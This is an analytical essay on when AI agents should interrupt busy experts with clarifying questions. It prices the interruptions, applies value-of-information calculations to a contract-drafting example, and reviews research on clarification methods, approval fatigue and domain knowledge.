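Coding agents provide more direct evidence. Claude Code can ask its user's permission before it runs a command, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure has the same weakness as the override rates, but Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers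 refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. The testers also worked in a mock environment, where none of their own code was at risk. For both reasons, the 13.6% is doubtful evidence of how professionals behave at work. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although testers who had answered 50 requests may have been tired.

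Some people respond by turning the questions off. In the same article, Anthropic reports that 62% of users had switched to a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files. A lawyer can do much the same by muting the agent's messages or telling it to use its own judgement, and then even an urgent question may not reach her.

A price can include this effect if someone estimates how much worse the important answers become. Suppose that once a week the agent asks the lawyer about something that would cost $10,000 to get wrong, and her answer prevents the mistake 90% of the time. If 20 trivial questions in the same week lower that to 80%, they cost the company another $1,000 on average, or $50 each, which would more than double the $42 price. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for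 experts who answer agents' questions.

A company that only times the answers will miss this cost. It may even think its questions are getting cheaper, because a lawyer who approves everything by reflex spends five seconds on each question instead of four minutes. The company can check for this by occasionally including a suggestion it knows is wrong, as the vendor did, provided that the lawyer has agreed to such tests and nothing happens if she approves it.

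### Questions that help the expert

Some questions save the expert trouble. The lawyer might realize from the agent's question that her instructions contradict the offer her company has already made to the supplier, or that nobody has decided on a cap. She would much rather learn this now than later from the supplier's lawyer.

Users of Claude Code seem to treat some questions as worth their attention. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans the agent asks them to approve, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. This may simply be because plans contain more to disagree with, but each justified rejection still stops a mistake before the agent builds on it.

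A question also costs less than the full price of the expert's time if it concerns a decision she still has to make. If the lawyer had to choose a cap before signing anyway, the question only makes her choose earlier. Suppose choosing takes three of her four minutes. The question then adds one minute of answering and ten of recovery, or $33 at $180 an hour.

The benefit of catching an error belongs with the value of the answer, and deducting it from the price as well would count it twice. This benefit is also hard to predict. *The impact of electronic consultation*, the Canadian study of children's specialists, found that 48.4% of the answers gave the family doctor a new or additional course of action and 48.9% confirmed what the doctor already planned, but these figures describe the benefit to the doctor who asked, not to the specialist. An agent has no comparable figures for how often its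 questions help the expert, and if it assumed that they usually do, it could justify asking about almost anything.

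## Deciding whether one question is worth its price

A question is worth asking if the expected improvement in the agent's decision, called the value of information, is greater than the question's cost. The $42 calculated for the liability cap question is only the cost. Researchers usually trace the value calculation to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984) reprints Howard's paper and its sequel.

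### How to calculate the value of an answer

The agent starts with the best it can do now. It lists its possible actions, works out the average result of each, and picks the highest. It then imagines each answer the expert might give, works out the best action after that answer, and averages those results according to how likely each answer is. The value is the difference between the two:

value = Σ P(y) × max E[U(a) | y] − max E[U(a)]

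Here y is a possible answer, P(y) is its probability, and U(a) is how good the result of action a turns out to be. E is the average over everything the agent is unsure about, and "max" means the agent takes the action with the highest average.

In the contract example, the agent gives the usual cap an 80% chance of being right. If it drafts with that cap, it has a 20% chance of causing a $600 redraft, which costs $120 on average. Drafting with the other cap would cost $480 on average, so the best it can do without asking is $120. If the lawyer always answers correctly, asking her removes the risk of a redraft, so her answer is worth $120. At a price of $42, asking saves $78 on average. At $140, asking loses $20 on average, so the agent should draft with the usual cap without asking.

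When an agent must choose between two options and the expert is always right, the agent should ask if its chance of error times the cost of an error exceeds the price of the question. This sets a confidence threshold. If an error costs $600, the agent should ask below 93% confidence when the question costs $42, and below about 77% when it costs $140. For an agent with good reason to be 95% sure, the answer is worth only $30, so it should not ask at either price.

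The value is an average, so a question can be worth asking even if its answer turns out to be useless. Howard's main example is a company that must bid for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what the lowest rival bid will be. The cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from zero to $2 million. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, with an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its own cost in advance would raise that by about $10,000 on average. Yet knowing the cost would leave the profit unchanged in 19 cases out of 32 and reduce it in seven, for example because the company lowered its bid when it would have won anyway.

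### Why some answers are worth nothing

A question has no value if the agent would do the same thing after every possible answer, however uncertain the agent was beforehand. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about an arrival deadline could settle the choice, but asking which airline the traveller prefers could not help, even though the agent would learn something new about the traveller.

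Uncertainty is a poor guide to what to ask. In Howard's bidding example, the company is unsure about both its own cost and its rival's bid, but learning the rival's bid is worth about $281,000, 27 times as much as learning the cost. If the company researched whichever uncertainty was easier to reduce, it could well choose the wrong one.

Some methods nevertheless score questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, which is called information gain. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses it to train agents to ask more specific questions. This seems sensible when most of what the agent doesn't know about the user's goal affects what it should do. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an agent called REVOIR that asks according to the value of information. On ambiguous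 factual questions, they compared it with an otherwise identical agent that used information gain and another that asked until its uncertainty fell below a set level. With the model GPT-5.4-mini, the two alternatives gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's but asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions. A language model played the user, so the tests didn't measure how much the extra questions would bother a busy expert such as a lawyer.

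### When the expert may be wrong

Howard pointed out that a source may be imperfect, either by chance or through "incompetence or mendacity". The lawyer is competent and honest, but she is in a hurry, so she may misread the question or forget what she agreed on the phone that morning.

Suppose she is right 90% of the time, whichever cap is correct. In 100 such contracts, the usual cap would be right in 80 and the other cap in 20. She would name the other cap 26 times and be right in 18 of them, so the agent should still follow her answer. It would then produce ten wrong drafts, which would cost an average of $60 per contract. Acting without asking costs $120 per contract, so her answer is worth $60.

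| How often the lawyer is right | Wrong drafts in 100 | Average redrafting cost | Value of her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | $0 | $120 |
| 95% | 5 | $30 | $90 |
| 90% | 10 | $60 | $60 |
| 85% | 15 | $90 | $30 |
| 80% | 20 | $120 | $0 |

If she were right 80% of the time, she would name the less usual cap 32 times and be right in only 16 of those cases. The agent would have no reason to prefer her answer to its own guess, because the two would be equally reliable. For the question to be worth $42, she has to be right at least 87% of the time.

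If her accuracy fell below 80%, the value of asking would stay at zero for an agent that ignored her whenever she named the less common cap, but an agent that always followed her answer would do worse than if it had never asked. At 70% accuracy, it would get 30 of every 100 drafts wrong, at an average cost of $180 per contract. Huang and colleagues make the more general point in *CLEAT* that an answer's value depends on what the agent does with it. In practice, an agent can hardly overrule a lawyer about her own contract, so it would do better not to ask when she is likely to answer carelessly, which also tends to be when an interruption costs her most.

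### Acting, asking or leaving it alone

An agent can also do nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed that software choose between acting, asking and doing nothing by comparing their expected utilities, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. He applied this to LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. LookOut could then fill in the appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

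Each option has one utility if the user wants the service and another if not. Doing nothing is best when the probability that the user wants the service is low, and acting is best when it is high. Asking is usually best in between, because an unwanted question is less annoying than an unwanted appointment, but answering a question is slower than getting the right action immediately. LookOut therefore had two probability thresholds. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one.

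The thresholds depend on the circumstances. When the user is deep in other work, an unwanted action does more harm, so the program needs to be surer before it acts. If questions also become more disruptive, the range in which asking is best shrinks and can disappear.

LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz observes that thresholds set by hand still imply utilities. In the contract example, a 90% confidence threshold implies that interrupting the lawyer costs $60. A company that already uses such a threshold can work out the price it implies and check whether that price is realistic. Horvitz reports a study of timing, but no test of whether LookOut made better decisions than a simpler rule would.

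For the contract agent, doing nothing could mean leaving the cap blank for the lawyer to fill in when she reads the draft. Suppose the blank costs $80 because the agent has to come back to other clauses that depend on the cap. Asking is still the cheapest option if a question costs $42, but at $140 a question, leaving the blank is cheaper than asking or guessing.

The agent might instead draft with its best guess and let the lawyer correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for this by treating a correction as another source of information. In one experiment with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, they let the simulated user correct answers instead of ending the conversation after the first. REVOIR was the only method that then needed fewer questions and corrections in total. By its calculation, acting and waiting for a correction was often as good as asking. Drafting first is reasonable if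 the lawyer will read the draft anyway and can change the cap in a minute, since a wrong guess then costs far less than $600. But she has to notice the wrong guess, so the agent should at least mark the clause.

### Letting a language model estimate the value

Howard could assume the probabilities in his example. An agent has to get them from somewhere, and Dong and colleagues get them from the language model itself. Their method works as follows:

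1. The model receives a list of possibilities, such as 15 diseases, and gives each a probability.
2. It writes several candidate questions that the user can answer with yes or no or by choosing from a list.
3. For each question, it predicts what the user would reply if each possibility were true. Together with the probabilities, this gives the chance of each reply.
4. It adds each imagined reply to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again.
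5. The agent calculates how good its best action would be after each reply, takes the average, and subtracts the value of acting now and the price of the question.

If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it, adds the real reply to the conversation and repeats the process. Otherwise, it acts.

The researchers tried this on four tasks. In the first, the agent guesses which of 100 animals the user has in mind, for a reward of 1. In the second, it picks one of 15 diagnoses from real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10. In the third, the flight task, it predicts which of three flights a traveller will prefer after seeing five earlier choices. The fourth is a simulated online shop, where the researchers removed details such as size and colour from the customer's request. They used two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and charged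 a fixed price per question.

They compared the method with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to stop, or asked until their stated confidence reached a threshold. They tried several fixed numbers and thresholds and used whichever did best, which is a hard standard because nobody using an agent could know the best setting in advance.

The method did particularly well on flights. At the lowest price per question, GPT-4.1 scored 0.36 after an average of 1.5 questions, while an agent that asked a fixed number of questions needed four to match that score. The paper also compares single runs of the animal and diagnosis tasks. In the animal game, where little was at stake, the agent guessed after about eight questions, although it was only 55% confident. With a 90% confidence threshold, it would have kept asking until the seventeenth. In the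 diagnosis task, the agent kept asking after its confidence reached 90%, when the same threshold would have stopped it, and corrected its diagnosis from irritable bowel syndrome to constipation.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but their tables show an alternative scoring higher in at least five. Three of these losses were small. On the animal and diagnosis tasks combined, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 with their method at the lowest price and 14.40 when it asked the largest fixed number of questions. (The tables imply that this score covers ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20.) On the shopping task, the method did only about as well as a good threshold.

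The other two losses matter more for busy experts, because they came at the two highest prices. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.10 per question, the method scored 1.38 on the combined task, while a 50% confidence threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20, the method scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities, an agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the price can't do worse, on average, than one that never asks. Unless these results were bad luck, the model must have overestimated what the answers were worth.

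### Questions about tool settings

An agent that acts through software has to fill in parameters, such as the date and destination of a flight. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) choose questions based on these parameters. They treat all possible values of an unspecified parameter as equally likely, and each answer rules some of them out. They value a question more highly if they expect it to raise the probability of the most likely complete set of values by more. In their own test with simulated users, the agent's coverage of ambiguous tasks rose by 7–39%, and it asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions than agents that used other methods.

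This approach takes the possible answers from the tool's definition, so the agent doesn't depend on a language model's opinion of its own confidence. But it treats those answers as equally likely, even when the agent knows otherwise. In the example, it would give each of the two possible caps a 50% chance. The lawyer's answer would then appear to be worth $300 instead of $120, and the agent would ask even at a price of $140. The method also treats every wrong value as equally bad. It penalises repeated questions about the same parameter and stops when the remaining questions are expected to help little, but neither rule depends on how busy the person is. A company could keep the list of parameters and add its own odds, stakes and prices.

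### How far to trust the estimates

The probabilities are the most obvious weakness. Dong and colleagues checked how often the models' top choices were right and found the models reasonably well calibrated on animals, but less so on diagnoses. (A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the things it rates 80% likely turn out to be true.) In the contract example, overconfidence does more damage than underconfidence. Suppose the agent assigns 95% probability to guesses that are right only 80% of the time. It skips a $42 question whose answer is worth $120, losing $78 on average. If it instead assigns 80% to guesses that are right 95% of the time, it pays $42 for an answer worth $30, losing only $12 on average.

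Small errors in confidence don't matter unless they change the decision. At a price of $42, the agent should ask the question at either 70% or 90% confidence. A company can record the agent's guesses and check how many of those it called 80% likely were right. It also helps to have the model rate separately how much the request leaves open and how confident it is in its next action, as *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) does. An agent may know exactly how to book a flight but not which one the traveller wants, and asking the traveller helps only with the choice of flight.

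*CLEAT* avoids most of these estimates by measuring the value of questions directly. During training, the agent continues from the same point in a conversation several times, sometimes asking a question and sometimes not. The difference in results shows what the question was worth to that agent, including any failure to use the answer well. A small program learns to predict these differences. With Qwen3-4B, a small language model, this method had the highest average score in all ten settings. Huang and colleagues also tried a version of Dong and colleagues' method, which raised the share of successes on a travel task from 27% to 49% but lowered the score on another task from 49% to 39%. Nobody can replay the same moment with a busy lawyer, so *CLEAT* has to train with simulated users, who may not answer as she would.

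The stakes are often invented as well. Nobody has shown that a correct diagnosis is worth exactly ten times as much as guessing an animal, and the $600 for a redraft is made up too. (For testing, *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this by calculating the value of each missing fact from an optimisation problem.) But the agent rarely needs an exact figure. If it has a 20% chance of error and a question costs $42, it should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than $210. The lawyer's company can probably say whether a wrong cap would cost more than that, even if it can't say whether the figure is $500 or $800. For harms that are hard to express in money, such as an injury to a patient, a rule that requires the agent to ask is safer than a made-up number.

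Another problem is that Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both look only one question ahead, which the latter acknowledge is short-sighted. Some answers are useful only in combination. Suppose the less usual cap is right only if the supplier has agreed to faster delivery and the finance director has approved the new price. If each has an independent 45% chance, both are true about 20% of the time. Learning that either one is true raises the chance that the less usual cap is right to only 45%, so the agent still drafts with the usual one. Each answer is worth nothing alone, but together they are worth about $120, and an agent that looks one question ahead would ask for neither.

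The effect can be large even in a simple guessing game. With 100 equally likely animals, a yes-or-no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so a one-step calculation values it at 0.01. An agent that must pay 0.05 per question would therefore ask nothing, even though seven well-chosen questions could identify the animal for 0.35 and earn a reward of 1. In the example from Dong and colleagues, however, the agent valued its opening question at 0.26 and carried on. The model seems to have overestimated the value of single questions and so, by chance, made up for looking only one step ahead. At a price of 0.20, seven questions would cost more than the reward, so the same overestimate would do harm, which may be why the method did badly at high prices.

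One remedy is to treat related questions as one. The contract agent could ask the lawyer about both the delivery terms and the finance director's approval in one message. If the second part took the lawyer another four minutes, the message would cost $54, still well below $120. Checking every pair in a list of ten questions takes only 45 calculations, but the number of larger groups soon becomes too great to check.

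The experiments assume a price for each question. Dong and colleagues use the same price for every question and acknowledge that this is a simplified measure of the burden on the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues base the price on word count in their tests on factual questions and set it to zero for short messages. Neither approach includes the time needed to recover from an interruption or sets a higher price for the tenth question of the day than for the first.

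The remedy is to try a range of prices and see whether the decision changes. If the lawyer spends four minutes noticing and answering the question about the cap, and zero to 15 minutes recovering, the question costs $12 to $57 at $180 an hour. The agent should ask at any price in that range, even if she is right only 90% of the time. At $600 an hour, the question costs $40 to $190, and a fully reliable answer is worth having only if the question takes less than 12 minutes of her time, which leaves less than eight for recovery.

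## Replacing questions with prior domain knowledge

When a question costs more than its answer is worth, the agent has to rely on its existing domain knowledge. The more the lawyer's time costs, the more a company gains by improving that knowledge before the agent starts work.

### The break-even error rate

The break-even error rate is the chance of error at which asking first and acting now have the same expected cost. If the expert always answers correctly, it equals the price of the question divided by the loss from a mistake. For the $600 redraft, that is 7% at $42 a question and about 23% at $140, so an agent with a 20% chance of error should ask at $42 and act without asking at $140.

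Suppose the company gives the agent a guide to its contract terms, and this cuts the chance of choosing the wrong cap from 20% to 5%. The agent always takes the cheaper of asking and guessing, so the guide is worth

min(c, e₀L) − min(c, e₁L)

per contract, where c is the price of the question, L is the loss from a mistake, and e₀ and e₁ are the error rates without and with the guide.

| Price of the question | Average cost without the guide | Average cost with the guide | Value of the guide |
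|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $12 (ask) | $12 (ask) | $0 |
| $42 | $42 (ask) | $30 (guess) | $12 |
| $87 | $87 (ask) | $30 (guess) | $57 |
| $140 | $120 (guess) | $30 (guess) | $90 |

When a question to the lawyer costs $12, the guide is worth nothing because the agent would ask with or without it. At $42, the guide lets the agent make a fairly safe guess instead of asking. At $140, the agent would guess even without the guide, but the guide prevents three quarters of its mistakes. The guide is never worth more than $90, however much a question costs.

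The guide often comes from the same busy expert. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a review of 75 articles about software projects, lists transferring knowledge from domain experts among the main difficulties. If the lawyer needs ten hours to write the guide at $180 an hour, it costs $1,800 and saves $12 per contract, so it pays for itself after 150 contracts. At $600 an hour, it costs $6,000 but saves $90 per contract, so it pays for itself after 67.

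The guide's value also depends on how it reduces the error rate. Suppose it completely settles three quarters of contracts and doesn't help with the rest, where the agent still has a 20% chance of error. The average error rate is again 5%. But at $42 a question, the agent can now ask about only the unsettled quarter, at an average cost of $10.50 per contract, so the guide is worth $31.50 instead of $12. The agent gets this extra benefit only if it can tell which contracts the guide settles.

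These figures assume that the agent's beliefs are well calibrated and the lawyer's answers are correct. If the guide makes the agent more confident but no more accurate, the agent skips $42 questions that it should ask, and the guide leaves the company worse off. Errors by the lawyer make the guide more valuable. If she is right only 90% of the time, asking costs $42 plus an average of $60 in redrafting, the break-even error rate rises to 17%, and the guide is worth $72.

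### The same trade-off between workers and their managers

Economists have studied this choice in firms. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveys models in which workers handle routine problems and pass harder ones to experts, whose time is limited. Teaching every worker everything would be expensive, so workers learn the common cases and ask about the rest. *Coase Meets Bellman* (2019) models a firm in which each layer learns until learning a little more would cost as much as passing the problem up. When communication becomes more expensive, the lower layers learn relatively more.

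*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) gives a formula for the number of experts a firm needs. If a worker can solve a share x of the problems that come up and asks an expert about the rest, and each consultation takes t units of the expert's time, the firm needs (1 − x)t experts per worker. Raising x from 80% to 95% cuts that number by three quarters, so one lawyer could support four times as many agents. Above a certain t, the firm does best to employ a worker who can solve every problem without asking.

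In this model, workers ask experts about every problem they can't solve, and the experts can solve all of them. An agent that mistakes a hard problem for an easy one doesn't ask, and the formula leaves out the resulting loss.

There is some evidence that firms behave as the theory predicts. In *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues studied firms in the United States and seven European countries. Production workers and plant managers had more autonomy where they had better software to find information themselves, and less where the firm had better communication technology, such as data networks, which makes it easier to refer a decision to someone else.

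Most of the $42 pays for the time the lawyer needs to refocus on her lease, and a better chat tool does little to shorten that. A company's agents therefore still need a guide, even if a chat tool makes questions very easy to send.

### How knowledge reduces the number of questions

Even when an agent has to ask, knowing which answers are likely can reduce the number of questions it needs. Suppose the lawyer's instructions have eight possible interpretations, all equally likely. Each yes-or-no question can rule out half of those remaining, so the agent needs three questions to find the right one.

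Now suppose the agent knows from experience that the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 for four of the interpretations, and 1/64 for each of the other four. (Cover and Thomas use these odds for a horse race in their textbook *Elements of Information Theory*.) The agent asks about the most likely interpretation, then the next, and so on. If the lawyer rejects the top four, two more questions separate the remaining four. The average number of questions is

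½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + 1/16 × 4 + 4/64 × 6 = 2.

That average equals the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of uncertainty given by −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each interpretation. Entropy is 3 for eight equally likely interpretations and 2 for these. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) states that the best strategy needs, on average, less than one question more than the entropy. The paper also proves that if the interpretations are numbered, an agent can stay within this limit using only two simple kinds of question, whether the right interpretation is number c and whether it comes before number c.

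The strategy saves questions on average, but a lawyer with one of the four rare interpretations in mind has to answer six, twice as many as if the agent had known nothing. If the agent is wrong about the odds and all eight interpretations are equally likely, the strategy takes an average of 4.25 questions, compared with three for an agent with no prior knowledge.

A lawyer would not put up with six messages in a row. The agent could list the options in one message, so that she has to recover from only one interruption. With domain knowledge, it could shorten the list to the three most likely interpretations and "something else", which would cover seven cases in eight without a further question.

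### Guessing what most people want

An agent may also know which preferences tend to go together. A traveller who chooses a cheap hotel probably wants a cheap restaurant as well, so the agent may not need to ask about both. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study how far an agent should rely on such patterns.

In this model, each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, such as budget and luxury travellers. Each preference departs from the group's usual taste with probability p. The agent knows these odds but not the user's group, which it can't ask about directly. It asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest. If B of its guesses are wrong, the user's score is n − k − B.

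A question therefore lowers the score as much as a wrong guess does, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer reveals enough about other preferences. With ten preferences, two groups of equal size and a 10% chance that any preference departs from the group's taste, an agent that asks nothing gets half of them wrong and scores 5. One question identifies the group fairly reliably and raises the expected score to about 7.4, but a second lowers it to about 6.6. If the chance of departure is 40%, even one question lowers the expected score, because the answer reveals so little about the group.

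The result changes when one group is much larger. Suppose 90% of users belong to it and the chance of departure is again 10%. An agent that asks nothing and assumes everyone has the majority's tastes scores 8.2. One question would reduce this to about 7.4, so the agent should not ask. But the 8.2 is an average of 9 for the majority and 1 for the minority, whose tastes the agent gets almost entirely wrong.

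Park and colleagues object to this as unfair and repeat the analysis with a measure that gives extra weight to users with low scores. When preferences follow the groups closely, a moderate extra weight makes it worth asking more questions. As the weight becomes very large, the best number of questions falls again. Asking about everything is never best in this model, because it would leave every user with a score of zero.

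They also tested the idea on real preferences, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. A program asked about some of the ten and filled in the most likely answers for the rest. This time the scoring penalized each question only 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess. Four questions gave the best average score. The best number rose to nine with a strong aversion to inequality, and to all ten with an even stronger one.

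In this experiment, asking one or two questions was no better than asking none, and the benefit appeared only with the third. An agent that considers only the benefit of its next question would therefore never have asked any.

The result for fairness depends on how the program guesses. Asking about all ten kinds gives everyone a score of 7, which is perfectly equal. But everyone likes exactly two kinds by definition, so a program that asked nothing and guessed that each person liked none would also give everyone the same score, 8. The experiment shows that more questions protect people with unusual tastes from a program that guesses the most likely values, but not that asking everything is the fairest policy. The experiment didn't use a language model. Both the paper's model and the experiment assume that questions burden everyone equally, which Park and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

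The contract agent's 80% accuracy can hide the same problem. The agent might be right four times out of five for every lawyer in the department, or it might always be right for four of the lawyers and always wrong for the fifth, who works for a subsidiary with unusual customers. The average cost of guessing is $120 either way, so at $140 a question the agent never asks, and the fifth lawyer has to have every contract redrafted. One $140 question to her would save $600 on each later contract, provided the agent keeps the answer. The company should check the error rate for each lawyer separately.

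### What knowledge does to an interviewer's questions

Requirements analysts face much the same problem as the agent. Before building a software system, they interview its future users to find out what it should do. Researchers have compared analysts who already know the users' field with analysts who do not.

Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi (2012), in *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews*, studied final-year information systems students. In class, the students interviewed each other about an imaginary system for a university library, a law firm, university registration or biomedical experiments. Later, in teams, they interviewed real customers for their graduation projects. Hadar and colleagues counted how many of the students' questions were specific to the field, such as what happens when a reader returns a book late, and how many would fit almost any system,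 such as how many people will use it.

| Interviews | Knowledge of the field | Specific questions | General questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In class | No | 1.68 | 9.43 | 11.11 |
| In class | Yes | 2.57 | 8.75 | 11.32 |
| Real customers | No | 1.00 | 8.33 | 9.33 |
| Real customers | Yes | 4.67 | 6.44 | 11.11 |

Students who knew the field asked a larger number of specific questions in both settings. The differences in general questions were small enough to be due to chance. In total, the knowledgeable students asked at least as many questions as the others, so knowing the field did not lead them to ask fewer. This doesn't contradict the example with eight interpretations, in which the agent stops once it has one particular answer. An interviewer has no such stopping point, and these students seem to have used their knowledge to go into more detail.

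The comparison with real customers involves only 21 teams, which chose their own customers and may have differed in other ways. Hadar and colleagues also did not measure whether the specific questions led to better requirements.

Aranda, Dieste and Juristo, in *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, measured something closer to that. Fourteen master's students in Madrid each interviewed a researcher who played the customer, once on a familiar subject and once on an unfamiliar one, for about 30 minutes each time. They then wrote a report of what they had learned. Three months later, after a course on requirements, 13 of them did the same with two new subjects. The score was the percentage of relevant items, such as concepts and processes, that appeared in the student's report.

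Knowing the subject added 7.3 percentage points, which was statistically significant only when the researchers combined both rounds. The choice of which of the two researchers played the customer made a much larger difference, 26.7 points. Scores were 20.9 points higher after the course, although the students had also gained practice by then. Knowledge may matter somewhat more than these results suggest, because ten students said they were familiar with stock trading, one of the supposedly unfamiliar subjects.

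The interviews on familiar subjects averaged 24 minutes and 27 seconds, compared with 30 minutes and 20 seconds for those on unfamiliar subjects. At $180 an hour, the difference would save about $18 of the lawyer's time. Aranda and colleagues suspect that students who knew the subject filled in some answers themselves instead of asking. If so, they did it well enough that their reports were still slightly better.

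### When knowledge hides a wrong assumption

Filling in answers from domain knowledge can also go wrong. Participants in the study by Hadar and colleagues made 222 statements about the benefits of domain knowledge and only 17 about its drawbacks, but 15 of those 17 came from students who had such knowledge, and students without it rarely mentioned any. One student with domain knowledge had skipped questions that seemed trivial and later realised that they had "basically decided the answer for the customer".

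Five professional analysts, with eight to 16 years of experience, took this risk more seriously, and all agreed that knowledge can lock an analyst into one point of view. One admitted to cutting customers off when the answer seemed obvious, and sometimes being wrong. Analysts at consulting firms also had a commercial motive to copy the last project, since that is the quickest way to earn the fee. An agent that drafts each contract from the previous one can make the same mistake without that motive.

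Some researchers conclude that a team needs a member who knows nothing about the field. The idea goes back at least to a 1969 conference on software engineering, where a participant recommended having "some intelligent ignoramus" read the documentation and find the holes. He added that such ignorance is precious because intelligent people don't stay ignorant for long. Niknafs and Berry, in *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, tested the idea with 40 teams of three. Ten teams had no members who were new to the field, ten had one, ten had two, and ten had three. Each team had half an hour to think of features for a word processor that handles both left-to-right scripts, such as English, and right-to-left scripts, such as Hebrew and Persian.

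Teams in which everybody knew the field had a median of 12 ideas, compared with 31.5 for teams in which nobody did. The median number of feasible ideas was also higher in the teams without knowledge, at 4.5 compared with 1.75. However, results varied so much from team to team that the mix of knowledge had no statistically significant effect on any measure. The teams also differed in background, since those without knowledge consisted almost entirely of computer science and software engineering students, who were a minority in the teams with knowledge. Niknafs and Berry still conclude that a newcomer with such a background helps, but their data can't separate the effect of the background from the effect of not knowing the field.

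Brainstorming is also a poor model of what the contract agent does. As Aranda and colleagues point out, brainstorming rewards original ideas, while an interview depends on two people understanding each other. The lawyer wants the right cap in her contract, and a list of original suggestions would not help her.

### Can questions stand in for expertise?

One argument that an agent can work without domain knowledge starts from the division of labour in the economists' models. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg quote the economist Harold Demsetz, who wrote that "direction substitutes for education". An agent can draft a correct clause without knowing why the company prefers one cap to another, as long as the lawyer tells it which to use. The students in Madrid collected almost as much information about subjects they did not know as about those they did. An outsider may also ask about things that insiders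 have stopped noticing, and a question the lawyer finds naive could lead her to discover that nobody has checked the supplier's insurance.

The opposing argument is that people can't ask about a choice they don't know exists. Liability caps often exclude certain losses, such as those from fraud. An agent that had never heard of such exclusions could ask the lawyer which cap she wants, get an accurate answer, and still draft a clause she would reject. One of the professional analysts said that without domain knowledge "you don't know what you don't know". The lawyer may think the exclusions are too obvious to mention.

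Both arguments are right about some gaps. A question can replace a good deal of expertise when the agent can see that something is missing, as with the cap. If the agent can't see the gap, it needs domain knowledge to know what to ask, though the answer to a general question may occasionally reveal the gap by luck. The value of the expert's time also matters. A beginner can ask a patient teacher basic questions, but a lawyer with a lease to finish will resent explaining what a liability cap is. According to earlier research that Aranda and colleagues cite, elementary questions also damage an analyst's credibility with customers.

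An agent that works with busy experts should therefore start from knowledge of the field and use questions for what remains. The risk of a fixed point of view is a reason to keep one open question, such as whether anything about this deal is unusual. The professional analysts said they ask general questions however well they know a field. If the agent adds such a question to a message it is sending anyway, answering it takes the lawyer perhaps a minute, which costs $3 at $180 an hour.

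### What general knowledge cannot supply

The agent cannot learn from general knowledge that the lawyer conceded the less usual cap by telephone this morning, and the guide would only raise its confidence in the usual cap to 95%. The guide might still be well calibrated, since an agent that is 95% sure should be wrong in one contract out of 20, and this could be that contract. At most, knowledge of the law or the company can help the agent judge when such a surprise is likely, for example when the supplier has just changed its delivery dates.

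A change of policy is more dangerous than a single exception. If the company decides to use the other cap from now on and nobody updates the guide, the agent's error rate goes from 5% to nearly 100%, and it makes the same mistake each time. An agent that no longer asks questions has one fewer way to find out about the change. The company could have it ask about one contract in 20, regardless of its confidence. At $42 a question, that adds an average of $2.10 per contract, and even at $140 it adds only $7.

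A high price per question can make guessing worthwhile, but it doesn't make the guesses more accurate. At $140 a question, an agent without the guide should draft 100 contracts without asking. This will save the company about $2,000 compared with asking every time, even though about 20 of the contracts will have the wrong cap. The agent should therefore mark each cap as a guess, so that readers know the lawyer has not confirmed it.

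## Spending a limited number of questions

A contract usually has several gaps, and the lawyer may not want to work out what each question costs. She may instead limit the agent to three questions about the supply contract. The agent then has to choose which gaps to ask about.

### What a limit of three questions implies

Suppose the agent finds ten open points and estimates what an answer to each would be worth, as it did for the liability cap. The estimates, again illustrative, are $400, $120, $90, $50, $45, $30, $20, $10, $5 and $2. If the agent can ask only three questions, it should ask about the first three points. It would choose the same three if it had no limit but each question cost between $50 and $90. A limit of three therefore has the same effect as a price in that range, but the lawyer doesn't have to set a price.

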